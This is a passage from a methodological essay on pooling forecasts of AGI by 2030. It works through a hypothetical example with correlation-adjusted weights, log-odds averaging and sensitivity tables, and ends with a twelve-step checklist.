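Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as performance weights or only slightly worse. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) reports that, for forecasts of COVID deaths, performance weights improved a combination of computer models but not a combination of human judgements. Metaculus found that its performance-weighted forecast had a slightly worse error score than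 the plain median on AI questions with a numerical answer (0.103 against 0.096), although it had done better on yes-or-no questions.

Learned weights work best with a lot of data. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined forecasts by language models in 16 groups that each shared more than a thousand questions. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, though with about seventy pairs per group, some of these results could have happened by chance. Adding more models didn't reliably help.

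Nobody has a thousand resolved questions from the people who forecast AGI, and the questions that exist are correlated. The preprint *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows how this correlation distorts the weights. If all the test questions depend on one thing that surprised everybody, a well-calibrated expert will miss many of them at once and look incompetent. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

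A good record is also weak evidence about the accuracy of any one forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts in the next. A record predicts someone's average over many questions much better, but AGI's arrival is one question, so it seems wise to raise or lower a group's weight by no more than a factor of two for its record. Reputation is no substitute for a record, since Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

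### Five colleagues, three superforecasters and a base rate

In October 2026, an invented reader called Priya wants to estimate the probability of AGI by the end of 2030. She defines AGI as an AI system, released or not, that can do any job done entirely at a computer at least as well as the median professional and at no greater cost. She has nine forecasts, all using this definition.

| Source | Forecast | Log-odds | Correlation | Weight |
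|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members of one community | 50% each | 0 | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Three superforecasters | 10% each | −2.20 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A base-rate model | 8% | −2.44 | – | 1 |

The weights are effective numbers of independent forecasters. They are the right weights if every forecaster is equally accurate and the groups' errors are unrelated, because each group then counts in proportion to the precision of its average. Priya multiplies each log-odds figure by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight:

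(1.19 × 0 + 1.5 × −2.20 + 1 × −2.44) / 3.69 = −1.55

The result, −1.55, converts back to a probability of 17%. If she had weighted by headcount, with weights of 5, 3 and 1, the answer would have been 27%.

The community's members forecast last year's AI benchmark results better than the superforecasters did, so she next tries doubling their weight to 2.38, which gives 24%. Doubling a group's weight assumes that its squared errors are half as large as everyone else's, which makes its typical error about 30% smaller. That assumption is generous, because the benchmarks tested only how well the community judges the pace of progress.

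| Weights | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 27% | 32% |
| Effective number | 17% | 22% |
| Effective number, community doubled | 24% | 29% |

Priya's calculation doesn't account for differences in skill within each group, and she guessed both correlations. She also assumed the groups' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if the superforecasters have read the community's essays or started from the same base rate.

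### What moves the answer

To find out which guesses matter, Priya changes one input at a time, starting from 17%.

| Change | New answer |
|---|---|
| The superforecasters say 1% | 7% |
| The base-rate model says 1% | 11% |
| The community's weight doubles | 24% |
| The superforecasters already used the base rate, so she drops it | 23% |
| She averages probabilities | 22% |
| The community's correlation is 0.4 | 21% |
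| The superforecasters' correlation is 0.2 | 16% |

Allowing for correlation lowered the headcount answer by ten points, but the exact correlation hardly matters. The two low forecasts affect the answer most, and both could plausibly be lower. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar years as trials, Davidson's formula gives only about a 1% chance of AGI in the four years from 2027 to 2030. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. Those forecasts were made before ChatGPT, so Priya shouldn't adopt the 1%, but she should find out how her three superforecasters arrived at 10%. If she averaged probabilities, changing their forecast to 1% would lower her answer only from 22% to 19%.

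She could report her result like this:

The combined forecast is about 17%, and other reasonable choices give 11% to 24%. The low end comes from using a stricter base rate, and the high end from giving the community double weight for its record on benchmarks. I estimated the correlations by judgment. All the forecasts use the same definition, and none depends on a condition about regulation.

The range covers the answers Priya would have reached with inputs she finds nearly as reasonable; it isn't a confidence interval. She can stop refining the range once every figure in it leads to the same decision. If she would postpone a ten-year software contract only when the chance of AGI by 2030 exceeded 40%, it makes no difference whether the answer is 11% or 24%.

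### Adding a view of one's own

So far Priya has deferred completely to others. That is sensible if she knows nothing about AI, although she still chose whom to include. She could instead use only her independent impression, say 30%, but that would discard most of the available evidence. A compromise is to treat her impression as one more forecast.

If she has studied the subject for a few weeks, she might give herself half the weight of an independent forecaster, which raises the answer from 17% to 19%. But if most of what she read came from the community, she is closer to a sixth member of it. Adding a sixth member with the same correlation raises the community's weight only from 1.19 to 1.20, and the answer stays at 17%.

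Forming her own view can still be worthwhile, even if it barely changes the total. If she has worked through the arguments, she can tell whether two forecasts share an assumption, and she may notice that one of them is about a different milestone. She should publish both the 30% and the 17% and say what each one represents.

### The same steps for a late-date community

Suppose instead that the five colleagues are public sceptics who each say 2%, also with a correlation of 0.8, and the other forecasts stay the same. Weighting each person equally gives 4.0%, and using effective numbers raises this to 5.7%. The discount for shared opinions raises the estimate this time because it always moves the estimate away from the correlated group and towards everyone else.

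Doubling the sceptics' weight would lower the figure to 4.4%, but they would have to meet the same standard as the first community to justify it. Their good forecasting record on jobs isn't enough, because Priya's question is about what AI can do.

### Ways to misuse the weights

It is easy to count one bias twice. Suppose Priya decides that enthusiasts are more likely to join the community, so she lowers its forecast from 50% to 35%. Her answer falls from 17% to 15%. If she then halves the community's weight for the same reason, her answer falls to 12%, although she has learned nothing new. Correcting the forecast should, if anything, raise the community's weight. Part of the correlation of 0.8 came from shared enthusiasm, and with that removed, the remaining errors should be less alike.

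A reader can also bias the result by discounting people she disagrees with more heavily. Suppose five people give a probability of 50% and five sceptics give 2%, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The pooled answer is 12.5%. Lowering the first group's correlation to 0.2, because its members seem like independent thinkers, raises the answer to 24%, while doing this only for the sceptics lowers it to 6%. Before using a discount, it helps to write down the evidence for it and check whether the other side would get the same discount for the same evidence.

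Readers may also be tempted to use weights as an excuse for not reading the arguments. Weighting treats each forecast as a measurement with some error, so it won't reveal that all five colleagues copied a mistaken growth rate, or that a system already in use meets the definition. A reader who discovers something like this should correct the forecasts first, because changing the weights can't fix them.

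Finally, the formula gives 17.4%, and the decimal is worthless. "About one in six" is as precise as the inputs allow.

### A checklist

1. Write down the event, the deadline and who decides whether it has happened. Drop or convert forecasts of anything else.
2. Turn each forecast into a probability for that deadline, and remove any conditions.
3. Ask for independent impressions. Where a forecaster gives only an overall view, note whose opinions it contains.
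4. Group people who share sources, employers, funders or models. Guess a correlation for each group and calculate its effective number.
5. List the incentives and selection effects in every group, including your own. Correct a forecast only where you can say which way the bias runs and roughly how large it is.
6. Ask what each forecaster assumed before seeing the evidence, and which event would change their mind.
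7. Add at least one base rate, and check whether anyone has already used it.
8. Adjust a group's weight for its record by a factor of two at most, and only for a record on similar questions.
9. Average the log-odds, then the probabilities, and explain any large difference.
10. Change each input in turn. Report a rounded figure, a range and the inputs that produce each end of it.
11. Repeat the calculation as if the group you agree with held the opposite view.
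12. Write down what would make you do all this again.

The last item needs observable events. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would cast doubt on long timelines: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The list should also include events that would favour later dates, such as a year in which the length of tasks AI can complete stops growing, or a law that halts the largest training runs. Changes in the evidence about forecasters belong there too, such as a new batch of resolved questions or the discovery that two sources share a model. A year passing without AGI is also a reason to recalculate.

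Priya can write a new probability next to each event in advance, which makes it harder to explain the event away later. She might plan to move to 35% if an AI system completes multiweek software projects unaided by the end of 2027, and to 12% if none does. Those two figures are consistent with her 17% only if she gives the milestone about a 22% chance.
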